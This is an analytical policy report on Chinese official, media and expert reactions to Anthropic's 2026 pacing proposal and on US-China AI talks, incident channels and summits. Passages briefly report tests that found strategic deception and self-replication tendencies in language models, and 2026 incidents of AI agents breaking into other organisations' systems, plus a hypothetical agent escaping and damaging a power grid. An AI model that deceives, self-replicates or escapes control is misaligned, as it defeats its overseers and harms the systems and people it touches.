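On 9 September, three days before Amodei's essay, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) said in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* that American accusations about distillation had no basis in fact or law. It described distillation as a neutral method that developers everywhere use, and claimed that American companies' own reports disclose extensive distillation of Chinese models. The ministry had responded similarly in July, when American officials accused Moonshot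 of distilling Fable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes in its translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, that the ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that the practice is common in both countries.

The charge of double standards is weaker than it looks because, as the ministry itself says, Chinese companies publish many of their models for anyone to use. An American company that distils one usually does so without unauthorised access. Anthropic objects to fraudulent accounts and the use of Claude against its terms. The ministry did not address the accounts but criticised such terms, saying that "certain US AI companies" abuse their strong position by imposing unfair conditions on users, such as broad geographic restrictions. It named no company, though Anthropic's rules fit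 the description. In the same statement, the ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington punished Chinese AI companies and said China was willing to discuss AI risks with the United States as an equal.

### The security minister's essay

Chen Yixin heads the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. His essay on the risks of AI appeared online the day after Amodei's, but it was probably not a reply. The Hong Kong news agency etnet reported that it also ran in the eighth issue of a magazine linked to China's internet regulator, so Chen probably wrote it before he could have read Amodei's.

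金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) gives long extracts. Chen lists six risks:

1. political rumours and propaganda made with AI
2. automated cyberattacks
3. theft and leaks of secrets
4. foreign monopolies that hold back other countries' technology
5. disruption of social order and the legal system
6. a change in the nature of war

Under cyberattacks, Chen names Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, writing that they mark a new stage in which attackers find vulnerabilities on an industrial scale and AI fights AI, with serious risks for China's critical infrastructure. Anthropic had imagined the reverse case, in which a Chinese lab built such a model first, but the models Chen names already exist. Bauschard's warning about a security dilemma lacked evidence of how Beijing thinks. Chen's essay supplies a little, showing that a senior official fears what the United States could do with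 Anthropic's technology, but not that he would take military risks to prevent it.

Chen and Anthropic also mean different things by "AI security". Chen's first concern is political security, by which he means protecting the party's rule and ideology from "hostile forces". Anthropic counts the use of AI for that kind of security among the dangers it wants to prevent. Loss of control is not one of the six headings in Chen's essay. His remedies, as the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao summarises them, include a national platform for monitoring AI risks, more research on Chinese chips and software, and deeper international cooperation. An American negotiator could work with the monitoring platform and the cooperation. The chip research is a predictable response from a government that has just been told its rival intends to keep it behind.

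### State media

Global Times, a tabloid owned by the party's main newspaper group, can be blunter than a ministry. Its editorial of 13 September called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook". According to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*, the editorial said his real aim was to curb Chinese AI and "exclude China from the global AI governance system". This misdescribes the September essay, whose third step is to seek agreements with China. That description better fits the coalition Amodei proposed in June, which China could join only by changing how it governs.

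HK01's *Anthropic籲放緩AI發展 環時：美國「科技右翼」端出冷戰劇本* reports that a Global Times editorial accepted that rapid progress had created a danger of losing control, which it called a problem for all humanity. The editorial argued that pacing would be pointless if it left China out. Amodei also says that global pacing needs China, so the disagreement is over the terms. The editorial called it a delusion to expect China to talk about safety with a country that is trying to contain it. In the version that Beijing Daily reposted, the editorial opens by comparing Amodei's proposal to a call against "involution" (内卷), the Chinese term for exhausting competition in which nobody gains. Chinese officials have campaigned against involution in several industries, so the idea of companies agreeing to ease off is familiar to Chinese readers, even if the editorial treats Amodei's version as a disguise.

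Global Times then quoted experts who agreed with it in *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). Xiang Ligang, a veteran telecoms commentator, called it contradictory to ask for China's cooperation while trying to slow China down. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, said technology companies have strong incentives to make AI sound more powerful and dangerous than it is. He argued that once people believe AI will decide the fate of nations, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" and its valuation rises.

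Liu's argument explains why a company might exaggerate, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic has done so, and the attack on Hugging Face happened regardless of its effect on valuations. The suspicion also exists outside China. Global Times quoted the BBC, The Atlantic and an American investor to support it.

Other state outlets had been criticizing Anthropic for months. In May, *Anthropic's Bid to Curb China's AI Sector Serves Its Own Business Interests* (Tang and Hu, 2026) said that "true high-tech enterprises despise" suppressing foreign competitors. It appeared in Science and Technology Daily, which belongs to China's science ministry. In June the newspaper returned to Anthropic's *2028* paper in *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), complaining that the company had recommended tougher measures "rather than advocating dialogue and cooperation", although Anthropic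 had supported safety dialogue in that paper. By September Amodei was proposing much more cooperation, but Chinese state media gave him almost no credit for it.

On 30 August, Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, published a post titled "Anthropic Has Contracted the American Disease". Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) says the account often signals official thinking. The post accused Claude of covertly monitoring users and set two conditions for any substantive talks on AI. The United States would have to prove that its own companies were subject to the same rules on safety, disclosure and audits, and both countries would have to decide together which matters were real security threats and which were ordinary technological competition.

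Amodei could accept most of the first condition, since he wants similar rules in American law. The second is harder for him to accept, because he sees a Chinese lead in AI as a security threat in itself, while Beijing sees it as competition.

### The ban on Chinese-controlled customers

China's response to Anthropic's 2025 ban on companies under Chinese control was initially mild. In *商业炒作!美国一AI模型扬言禁止中企使用*, Li (2025) reported for Global Times that the Foreign Ministry repeated its usual objection to politicising technology and trade. Xiang, whom the newspaper also consulted, called the ban commercial hype. He thought Anthropic had flattered itself by supposing Chinese companies depended on it, and that the ban would have no real effect.

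Chinese complaints since then suggest that it did matter. The Commerce Ministry would have little reason to protest about geographic restrictions that did not harm China. People familiar with official thinking told Bloomberg that Chinese officials were growing anxious about Mythos being used against their country and questioned why Anthropic would not let China use such systems for normal purposes. In a July column for Science and Technology Daily, *正听丨谁才是全球AI领域的“超级反派”？*, Hu (2026) contrasted Anthropic and OpenAI, which shut out Chinese users, with Chinese models that anybody may use. He also repeated allegations that Anthropic had put code for monitoring Chinese users into its programming tool, and a report that the US National Security Agency was using Mythos for cyberattacks.

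Of these complaints, the reported work for the NSA probably hurts Anthropic's hopes of cooperation the most. Chinese officials would find it harder to dismiss than a quarrel over terms of service, because it would mean that a company asking to discuss safety is also helping American spies attack Chinese networks. Yet Hu, too, ended by saying that the United States and China should manage AI's risks together.

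Beijing is also inconsistent about whether it wants access to American technology. Chen warned in his essay that Chinese users had caused large data leaks by putting sensitive information into foreign AI products. Chinese officials were just as ambivalent about Nvidia's H200 chip. They seem to want China to be able to use American technology without depending on it.

### The resignation of Yao Shunyu

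The ban also contributed to at least one employee's departure from Anthropic. Yao Shunyu, a physicist from China, joined the company in 2024 and left within about a year for Google DeepMind. (He is not the Yao Shunyu who left OpenAI for Tencent, whose given name is different in Chinese.) In an October 2025 blog post, he attributed about 40 per cent of his decision to Anthropic's "anti-China statements", and he objected especially to its description of China as an adversarial nation. He believed most people at Anthropic would disagree with that description. He said his other reasons were more complicated and mostly involved internal matters he could not disclose.

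This is one man's account of a decision with several causes, but it is the clearest evidence that Anthropic's statements do harm that its policies alone might not, because Yao complained about what the company had said and then joined another American company that does not offer its best models in China. Anthropic recruits from a field in which many of the best researchers are Chinese, and it needs people whom scientists in both countries trust. Yao might have been one of them. However, his resignation is not evidence of how researchers inside China see Anthropic, since he was working in California and could speak freely.

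### What Chinese experts fear

Anthropic has good reason to look for allies among Chinese scientists. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a large state-backed research institute, tested 18 language models for seven risks: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, deception, self-replication, uncontrolled AI research, and collusion between AI systems. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) says the laboratory found biological and chemical risks in most of the models and signs of strategic deception in several.

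The laboratory's researchers put the biological finding more cautiously in their own report. They set a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for unacceptable danger. No model crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for manipulation, and some reasoning models crossed it for deception or self-replication. The researchers could not rule out that most models had also crossed it for biological and chemical weapons, and said they would need more detailed tests to be sure. No model crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research, but those two results are now badly out of date because they predate Mythos and the speed-up in AI research that changed Amodei's mind.

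The Shanghai laboratory's choice of subjects remains relevant. The state-backed institute was testing for uncontrolled research, deception and biological weapons, which also worry Anthropic, more than a year before Amodei's essay. It worked out its thresholds with Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that specialises in AI safety and has contacts abroad. Anthropic's observation that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese companies had published safety results can still be correct, since the laboratory is not one of the companies selling models.

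Chinese rules also combine real concern with limited action. The 2025 version of the government's safety framework warned that AI could make biological, chemical and nuclear weapons easier to develop and could copy itself beyond human control. It also warned that open foundation models make misuse spread more easily, which is nearly identical to Amodei's objection to open-weight models. But the framework is guidance and bans nothing, and Chinese companies continue to release strong open models with their government's encouragement. Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024, but Anthropic's count suggests that few have published much testing since. The Foreign Affairs article concludes that talk about AI risk is still more common than policy in China, and that regulators long cared mainly about stopping models from producing politically sensitive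 text.

At a press conference on 1 September 2026, Wang Lihong of China's internet regulator set out five kinds of AI safety risk, according to 界面's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026). This was before Amodei's essay and two weeks before version 3.0 of the framework.

### Do Chinese experts want to slow down?

MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects statements by Chinese leaders and scientists about catastrophic risk. Xi said in July 2026 that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". In 2023 China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, wanted humanity to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Andrew Yao, one of China's most eminent computer scientists, has warned that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people.

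Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences has been more cautious about AI development than Amodei. In 2023 he signed an open letter asking companies to pause the training of their most powerful models, when Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense. He told Concordia AI in 2024 that a superintelligence might see humans as humans see ants. In April 2026 he told Senator Sanders's panel that there was no practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to avoid catastrophe. Xue Lan, a governance scholar at Tsinghua University, spoke on the same panel about the form of an agreement. He said that existing regional and bilateral efforts were fragmented and less effective than they should be.

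Yao, Zeng and Xue all help lead the China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart to the AI safety institutes abroad. Anthropic could start there if it wanted Chinese partners. But MIRI, which wants a worldwide halt to superintelligence development, picked statements that make an agreement look possible. None of the statements is about Anthropic or Amodei's plan, and apart from Zeng's support for a pause, they contain little about how fast AI should be developed. A government can promise to prevent loss of control through better monitoring and emergency plans while developing AI as fast as it can, and Xi's speech is at least as consistent with that policy as with a slowdown.

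Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University has sided with Anthropic on a narrower matter, the military use of Claude. Early in 2026 the US government told its agencies to phase out Claude because Anthropic would not let the armed forces use it for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Jiang discusses the dispute in *Anthropic and the Risks of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In the original interview, with China Daily, he said that current language models were too unpredictable for either use, and he called for international red lines and talks between the major powers. Criticising the Pentagon carries no risk for a Chinese scholar, which may be partly why he liked Anthropic's position. But he later named export controls, which Anthropic supports, as an obstacle to cooperation, so he evidently can judge the company's policies separately.

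### What people say in private

Nearly everything known about Chinese opinion of Anthropic comes from people speaking in public, most of them to state media. Global Times reporters choose whom to interview and what to print. An expert who partly agreed with Amodei would have had little reason to tell them so on the weekend the paper was calling his essay a Cold War playbook.

Bloomberg's account of officials' worries about Mythos is the best evidence of private opinion in government, but it relies on unnamed sources. Company leaders have said even less. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng has commented on chips, but not in response to Amodei's plan. Alibaba did not respond when Anthropic accused it of using Claude through thousands of fraudulent accounts. There appears to be no survey of Chinese AI researchers' views on Anthropic or on slowing down. Silence could reflect sympathy, resentment or indifference,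 and outsiders cannot tell which is most common.

### Has Anthropic discredited safety concerns in China?

Anthropic may have damaged its own cause. By arguing for safety and containment together, it may have led Chinese readers to see every warning about AI as a trick to keep them behind. Sheehan and Zhuang expected the party to respond to attacks on it and ignore the accompanying proposal, and the Global Times editorial did much the same.

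The case of Xiao Qian, a Tsinghua scholar, gives this reading some support. In April 2025 Xiao argued for building trust between the two countries to address "the existential risks of AI". In September 2026 Xiao told Global Times that Amodei wanted more restrictions on Chinese companies to protect Anthropic's competitive advantage against open Chinese models. Xiao shares Amodei's worry and wants cooperation, and so ought to be among the first to welcome his third step, but Xiao's name appeared in an attack on him instead. Liu's remarks go further, because readers who accept that companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations have a reason to doubt the danger too.

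But the damage to Anthropic's reputation has not obviously spread to AI safety in general. The editorial writers who called Amodei a hypocrite agreed that loss of control threatens everyone. Chinese authorities published the new safety framework on the same day that Guo complained about threat narratives. Xiao questioned Amodei's motives but did not retract any earlier statements about existential risk. Showing that Anthropic had discredited safety work would require a case in which a Chinese official or lab dropped a safety measure, or a researcher lost an argument at work, because the idea now sounded American. No such case has come to light, though one inside a ministry or a company probably would not become public.

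The harm may be narrower: Anthropic could be poorly placed to promote its own proposal in China, even if the proposal remains acceptable there. Zeng and Xue were willing to appear in public with Sanders, who was not asking for chip controls. It would be much harder for them to appear with Amodei, whatever they think of his ideas, after the party's press has called his plan a scheme to contain China.

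### Would Beijing say the same anyway?

The other reading is that the Chinese government's position follows from its interests and Anthropic's language hardly matters. The dates support this. In June, a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman said that AI should not become a field of confrontation between major powers (Zhao, 2026, *China calls for open, inclusive AI development amid concerns over bloc confrontation*). Guo said the same in September, and his remark about improving measures against loss of control closely followed Xi's speech in July. The Commerce Ministry had accused the United States of monopoly and hegemony before Amodei's essay came out. Without the dates, it would be hard to tell which official statements came after the essay.

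China's positions clearly serve its interests. It opposes controls on advanced chips because it is short of them. It praises openness because its companies gain customers abroad by giving models away. It wants the UN in charge because it has more support there than in any group of rich democracies. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told The Korea Times that each country wants to make sure the other cannot gain a technological chokehold over it. She thought Beijing would naturally ask what cooperation on frontier safety could look like while Washington was restricting its access to frontier computing. Beijing would ask this whatever tone Amodei took.

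This reading explains the ministries' response better than the press's. OpenAI also keeps its models from Chinese users, and Chen and Hu criticised both companies, yet Yuyuantantian chose Anthropic for its title. Anthropic seems to have drawn that attention by saying more about China than its competitors do. The extra hostility has hurt its reputation with the Chinese public and perhaps with scholars like Xiao, but the government's formal position has barely changed.

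If China's interests determine Beijing's response, as the second reading holds, softer language from Anthropic will gain it little from the ministries. But Anthropic's policies help determine those interests. It lobbies for the chip controls that the ministries oppose, and it built the model that worries China's security minister. The second reading is therefore a much better defense of Anthropic's language than of its policies.

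## What have Washington and Beijing agreed on AI so far?

The United States and China have agreed to discuss the risks of AI, to warn each other about serious incidents and to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. They agreed to all this while American chip controls were in force, but none of it limits what either country may build.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

In October 2023 the Biden administration tightened the chip export controls it had imposed a year earlier. Two weeks later the United States and China both signed a declaration on AI risks at Britain's AI summit, and in mid-November Biden and Xi agreed to start official talks on AI.

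Those talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, then a White House official, led the American delegation with Seth Center of the State Department. Chhabra had also worked on the chip controls, so he had dealt with both parts of Anthropic's China policy, competition and cooperation, before he joined the company. In Geneva the Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement.

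NDTV points out that during the Geneva talks the United States had a comfortable lead, and China had not yet used its rare earths against the chip controls. If a large lead makes China readier to agree, those talks should have been a good opportunity. The governments did not hold another round of AI talks until September 2026. By then the lead was smaller and China had shown that it could retaliate, but the two sides agreed on more. This is only one comparison, and the rogue-agent incidents of 2026 had given both governments a new reason to talk. Still, the comparison doesn't support Anthropic's view that engagement goes best when the American advantage is large.

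Biden and Xi went slightly further in Lima on 16 November 2024, when both affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither had to concede anything, since no leader seems to want a machine to start a nuclear war. Under the statement, an AI system could still detect a supposed attack and recommend a response, and a president with only minutes to decide might simply approve it. On 2 December the United States restricted more chipmaking equipment and advanced memory chips, and China answered the next day with its minerals ban, but neither government withdrew the statement.

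### From Beijing to Washington, 2026

Trump went to Beijing in May 2026, the first visit by an American president since 2017. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) describes an agreement to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability" and an invitation for Xi to visit Washington in the autumn.

The next AI talks were meant to follow up on that summit, according to *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a paper from the Center for American Progress (CAP), a left-leaning think tank. Their subject was unsettled until late. In August, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of guardrails to keep powerful models away from terrorists and other non-state groups. American officials also suggested asking AI companies in both countries to "police themselves" and share information about AI-driven cyberattacks. One report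 denied that there would be any AI talks.

The AI talks took place a few days before Xi's visit. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that they were part of the eighth round of trade consultations, which China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called candid and constructive. The Treasury led the American side, whereas security and foreign-policy officials had led it in Geneva. Including AI in the trade consultations gives it a regular place on senior officials' agenda. It also ties AI to tariffs and rare earths, so the AI dialogue could stall if the trade truce collapses. Anthropic wants Washington to keep its chip export controls whatever happens on safety, which is harder when the same officials are negotiating both.

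### Two accounts of the September summit

The White House published its account of the summit on 25 September, and the Chinese government published its own the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
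| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed to establish it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all AI, so the dialogue covers AI in general, not just systems far more capable than humans. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the White House's claim that both leaders had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text says AI. Otherwise the American and Chinese passages are so similar that officials probably drafted them together. Neither mentions a slowdown or the ban on AI-assisted biological weapons that Amodei had hoped for.

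### What the incident channel still needs

InfoCom noted that the announcement gave no start date for the channel and did not specify which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to disclose. On 10 November, Bessent still described the channel as something the two governments had agreed to set up.

Voice of America's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports several analysts' views on what might trigger a call. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would produce early warnings, but American officials would have to admit to many embarrassing failures by American companies.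 Under Chan's, a call might come only after serious harm had occurred.

Triolo adds that both governments would first need reporting rules for their own companies, and probably technical staff to handle the reports. He also thinks the channel will last only if both sides protect sensitive information. A useful report on how an agent escaped might describe a security flaw that the other country's spies could exploit.

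Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. No government is likely to report its own attacks. But if an American AI agent escaped and damaged a Chinese power grid, American officials would urgently need to persuade Beijing that nobody had ordered it. They would be more convincing if the technical staff on both sides already knew each other.

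A channel is also useless if nobody answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. CAP concedes that the two countries have had mixed experience with emergency lines but still thinks this one is worth having.

### The November meeting in Shenzhen

Bessent had higher hopes for the next meeting. In a speech reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said he expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. This is close to the second of Amodei's four levels of agreement, although sharing test methods does not commit either country to using them.

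Six days later the United States restricted China's remote access to advanced chips, and three days after that Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the two leaders holding hands and briefly hugging, though they had not settled their disputes over AI chips and export controls.

Bessent then announced what would be the most substantial agreement so far. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports his claim that both presidents wanted humans involved in military decisions that use AI. This would extend the Lima statement well beyond nuclear weapons, but Bessent was inconsistent about how far. He first said "any military decisions" and then "major military actions". An armed drone that chose its own target might violate the first version but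 not the second.

The Chinese version is more general. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi calls for more coordination against AI safety risks and says AI must always remain under human control. This covers civilian AI as well but sets no specific rule for the armed forces. Until both governments publish the same wording, each can interpret the promise as it likes.

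Trump and Xi also agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). On the same day, they and Vladimir Putin signed a declaration on reducing nuclear risk, according to La Voce di Venezia's *Trump, Xi e Putin firmano una dichiarazione per ridurre il rischio nucleare* (2026).

Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the AI dialogue in November. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the leaders' conversation there may have counted as the promised exchange. If so, it is unclear when officials compared test methods, since that requires specialists and more time than a leaders' meeting usually allows. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

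### Why Washington refuses to slow down

On 8 September, four days before Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Bessent rejected a pause: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that he also warned that week that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race. Trump attacked Amodei's proposal when it appeared, and at the September summit he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit* reports that in Shenzhen he admitted AI had "some bad elements" but told other leaders that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation".

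Bessent's claim about China is a prediction, and there is no sign that American officials have tested it by making China an offer. CAP wanted them to ask China directly whether it was open to ways of slowing development when AI posed a real security threat. CAP also saw that Bessent's remark was ambiguous. Chinese agreement could change his mind if Chinese refusal is really what stops him, but nothing China offers will make a difference if that refusal is only an excuse.

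Even if China would refuse, Bessent's argument doesn't rule out a temporary slowdown, because a country that is seven months ahead can slow down for a while without its rival's consent. Amodei's rule is based entirely on this point. Bessent could reply that any loss of the lead is too dangerous because nothing matters as much as winning. But that reply would ignore the danger that an American company loses control of its AI on the way, and his support for an incident channel suggests that he takes this danger seriously.

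The administration has also been more willing to hold models back than its speeches suggest. CAP describes a secret, nominally voluntary licensing system for frontier models that grew out of an executive order in June. According to CAP, the government used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks, and had OpenAI agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. The system exempts Chinese open-weight models, so American companies face tighter limits in the United States than their Chinese rivals do. These measures delay model releases, not development, but they show that the administration will accept some commercial cost for security.

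### Which of Anthropic's requests does Washington accept?

The administration's position is closer to Anthropic's than Trump's attacks on Amodei suggest. The table gives it as of late November 2026.

| What Anthropic wants | The administration's position |
|---|---|
| No advanced chips for China | Mostly accepts, but licenses sales of the H200 |
| Limits on China's remote access to chips | Accepts, since the rule of 16 November |
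| Action against distillation | Accuses Chinese companies, but had imposed no sanctions by mid-September |
| An incident channel with China | Agreed |
| Tests before release, in both countries | Wants to exchange methods with China |
| Pacing, at home or with China | Rejects |

Washington therefore accepts most of what Anthropic wants done to keep China behind, but only the least demanding part of what it wants on cooperation. Like Amodei, Bessent thinks the US can keep China behind and still cooperate with it. When he announced the military agreement in an interview, he said American companies had to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and that competition would not affect the agreement.

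The administration rejects a slowdown in AI development, but Amodei wants a lead over China in large part to make a slowdown possible. Anthropic's lobbying is therefore more likely to produce chip controls alone than chip controls and a slowdown together. Anthropic would still consider that better than a Chinese lead, but the controls would not provide any of the time for safety work that Amodei wants.

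### What to discuss next

CAP proposed five results for the September talks. The summit delivered one of them, an emergency line that CAP called an "AI red phone", and part of another, a regular working group with a date for its next meeting. The rest of CAP's list could serve as an agenda for later rounds:

- a shared definition of a "genuine security threat" from AI
- a joint declaration that research on alignment and control should be public
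- a statement by both presidents on the risk of losing control of AI

The definition addresses one of the two conditions in the Chinese state broadcaster's August post. A broad definition would fail immediately, because Bessent and Amodei both consider a Chinese lead a threat in itself. A list of specific events, such as a model copying itself onto computers outside its company, might work better. CAP similarly suggests starting with a narrow definition. It also suggests opening the talks with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack and letting Chinese officials ask questions.

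CAP argues that Beijing has a selfish reason to take part. The Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, and a runaway AI that caused nationwide chaos could threaten its rule. Chinese leaders probably believe they can manage their own companies and worry more about an American company rushing out a dangerous model. CAP doesn't prove that they think this way, but the security minister's complaint about Claude Mythos fits that view.

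CAP thinks the United States might gain from publishing research even if China shared nothing in return, because Chinese developers could use American methods to make their open-weight models safer. This argument is persuasive for methods of containing and monitoring AI, but less so for alignment methods that also make models more useful.

The IFP report proposes that the two governments use their dialogue to prepare for conditional pacing. They would identify the kinds of automated AI research most likely to cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. If a company passed a threshold, its government would give it incentives to move staff and compute to safety research or to spreading the AI it already had. Trump would not have to slow anything today, and the two governments would not have to agree on how fast AI is improving. The evidence on that is mixed. Anthropic's tests show AI improving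 faster since Mythos, while Epoch's had found no recent speed-up by August 2026.

The difficulty would come when a company reached a threshold, because the country in the lead would then have the most to lose by keeping its word. IFP is therefore right to want ways to verify compliance ready beforehand. It also wants tighter chip controls, so its plan faces the same Chinese suspicion as Amodei's.

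Leicht, of the Carnegie Endowment, would begin with American companies. They would have to agree on what counts as paced development, such as limits on capabilities or on how they divide their compute, and then on how to check compliance. The government would turn the agreement into law so that nobody could defect, and later extend it abroad. He doubts that Trump will be interested or that Congress will act in time.

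CAP would start with China, but the two approaches can proceed at the same time. The incident channel already needs American reporting rules to work, and specialists can compare definitions while Congress debates. At a Council on Foreign Relations panel reported by Voice of America, Chris McGuire, a former White House official now at the council, said September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship can accommodate. He said China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks. If he is right, negotiators could realistically aim for incident-reporting thresholds in the next round, but not a limit on AI research.

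### How binding is it?

The announcements on AI set up no inspections or penalties, and a new president could abandon all of them. A more immediate risk is that the two governments won't follow through. After the Geneva talks, 28 months passed before the next official talks on AI, although neither government had publicly renounced them. The 2026 dialogue benefits from the two presidents having met three times in seven months, but that could also make it depend on how well they get on.

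Chip controls do not prevent agreements of this kind. In December 2024 and November 2026, Washington tightened the controls within weeks of an AI agreement or a summit, and the agreements survived. But the agreements required so little of China that they don't show whether it would accept a limit on its own AI development.

### Did Anthropic's words help or hurt?

Anthropic's statements had no obvious effect on the results. Officials were already planning the September talks, and Bessent had already refused to pause, before Amodei's essay appeared, so the essay caused neither. It did not derail the talks either, since the two governments announced the channel he later applauded only 11 days after the Chinese Foreign Ministry accused him of fearmongering.

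There are some signs of influence in both directions. In its post, the Chinese broadcaster asked why China should restrict its models while companies like Anthropic escaped independent audits, so Anthropic's reputation in China gave Beijing an argument to use against Washington. CAP thinks the United States had already mostly met this demand through its licensing system, state investigations of OpenAI and an Illinois law that will require outside audits from 2028. But Chinese officials can't check a secret licensing system, so publishing its rules would be an easy way to answer them.

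A White House official told reporters that Trump had contacted some chief executives before the summit to hear their views on the safety controversy. Amodei's essay had helped cause that controversy and may have made AI more prominent when the leaders met, but the official did not say whom Trump had contacted or what they told him.

CAP gives more weight to the shock of AI agents breaking into other organisations' systems, which it thinks made leaders in both countries more willing to talk. Some of those agents were Anthropic's, so if CAP is right, the company's accidents may have done more to encourage cooperation with China than its essays did.
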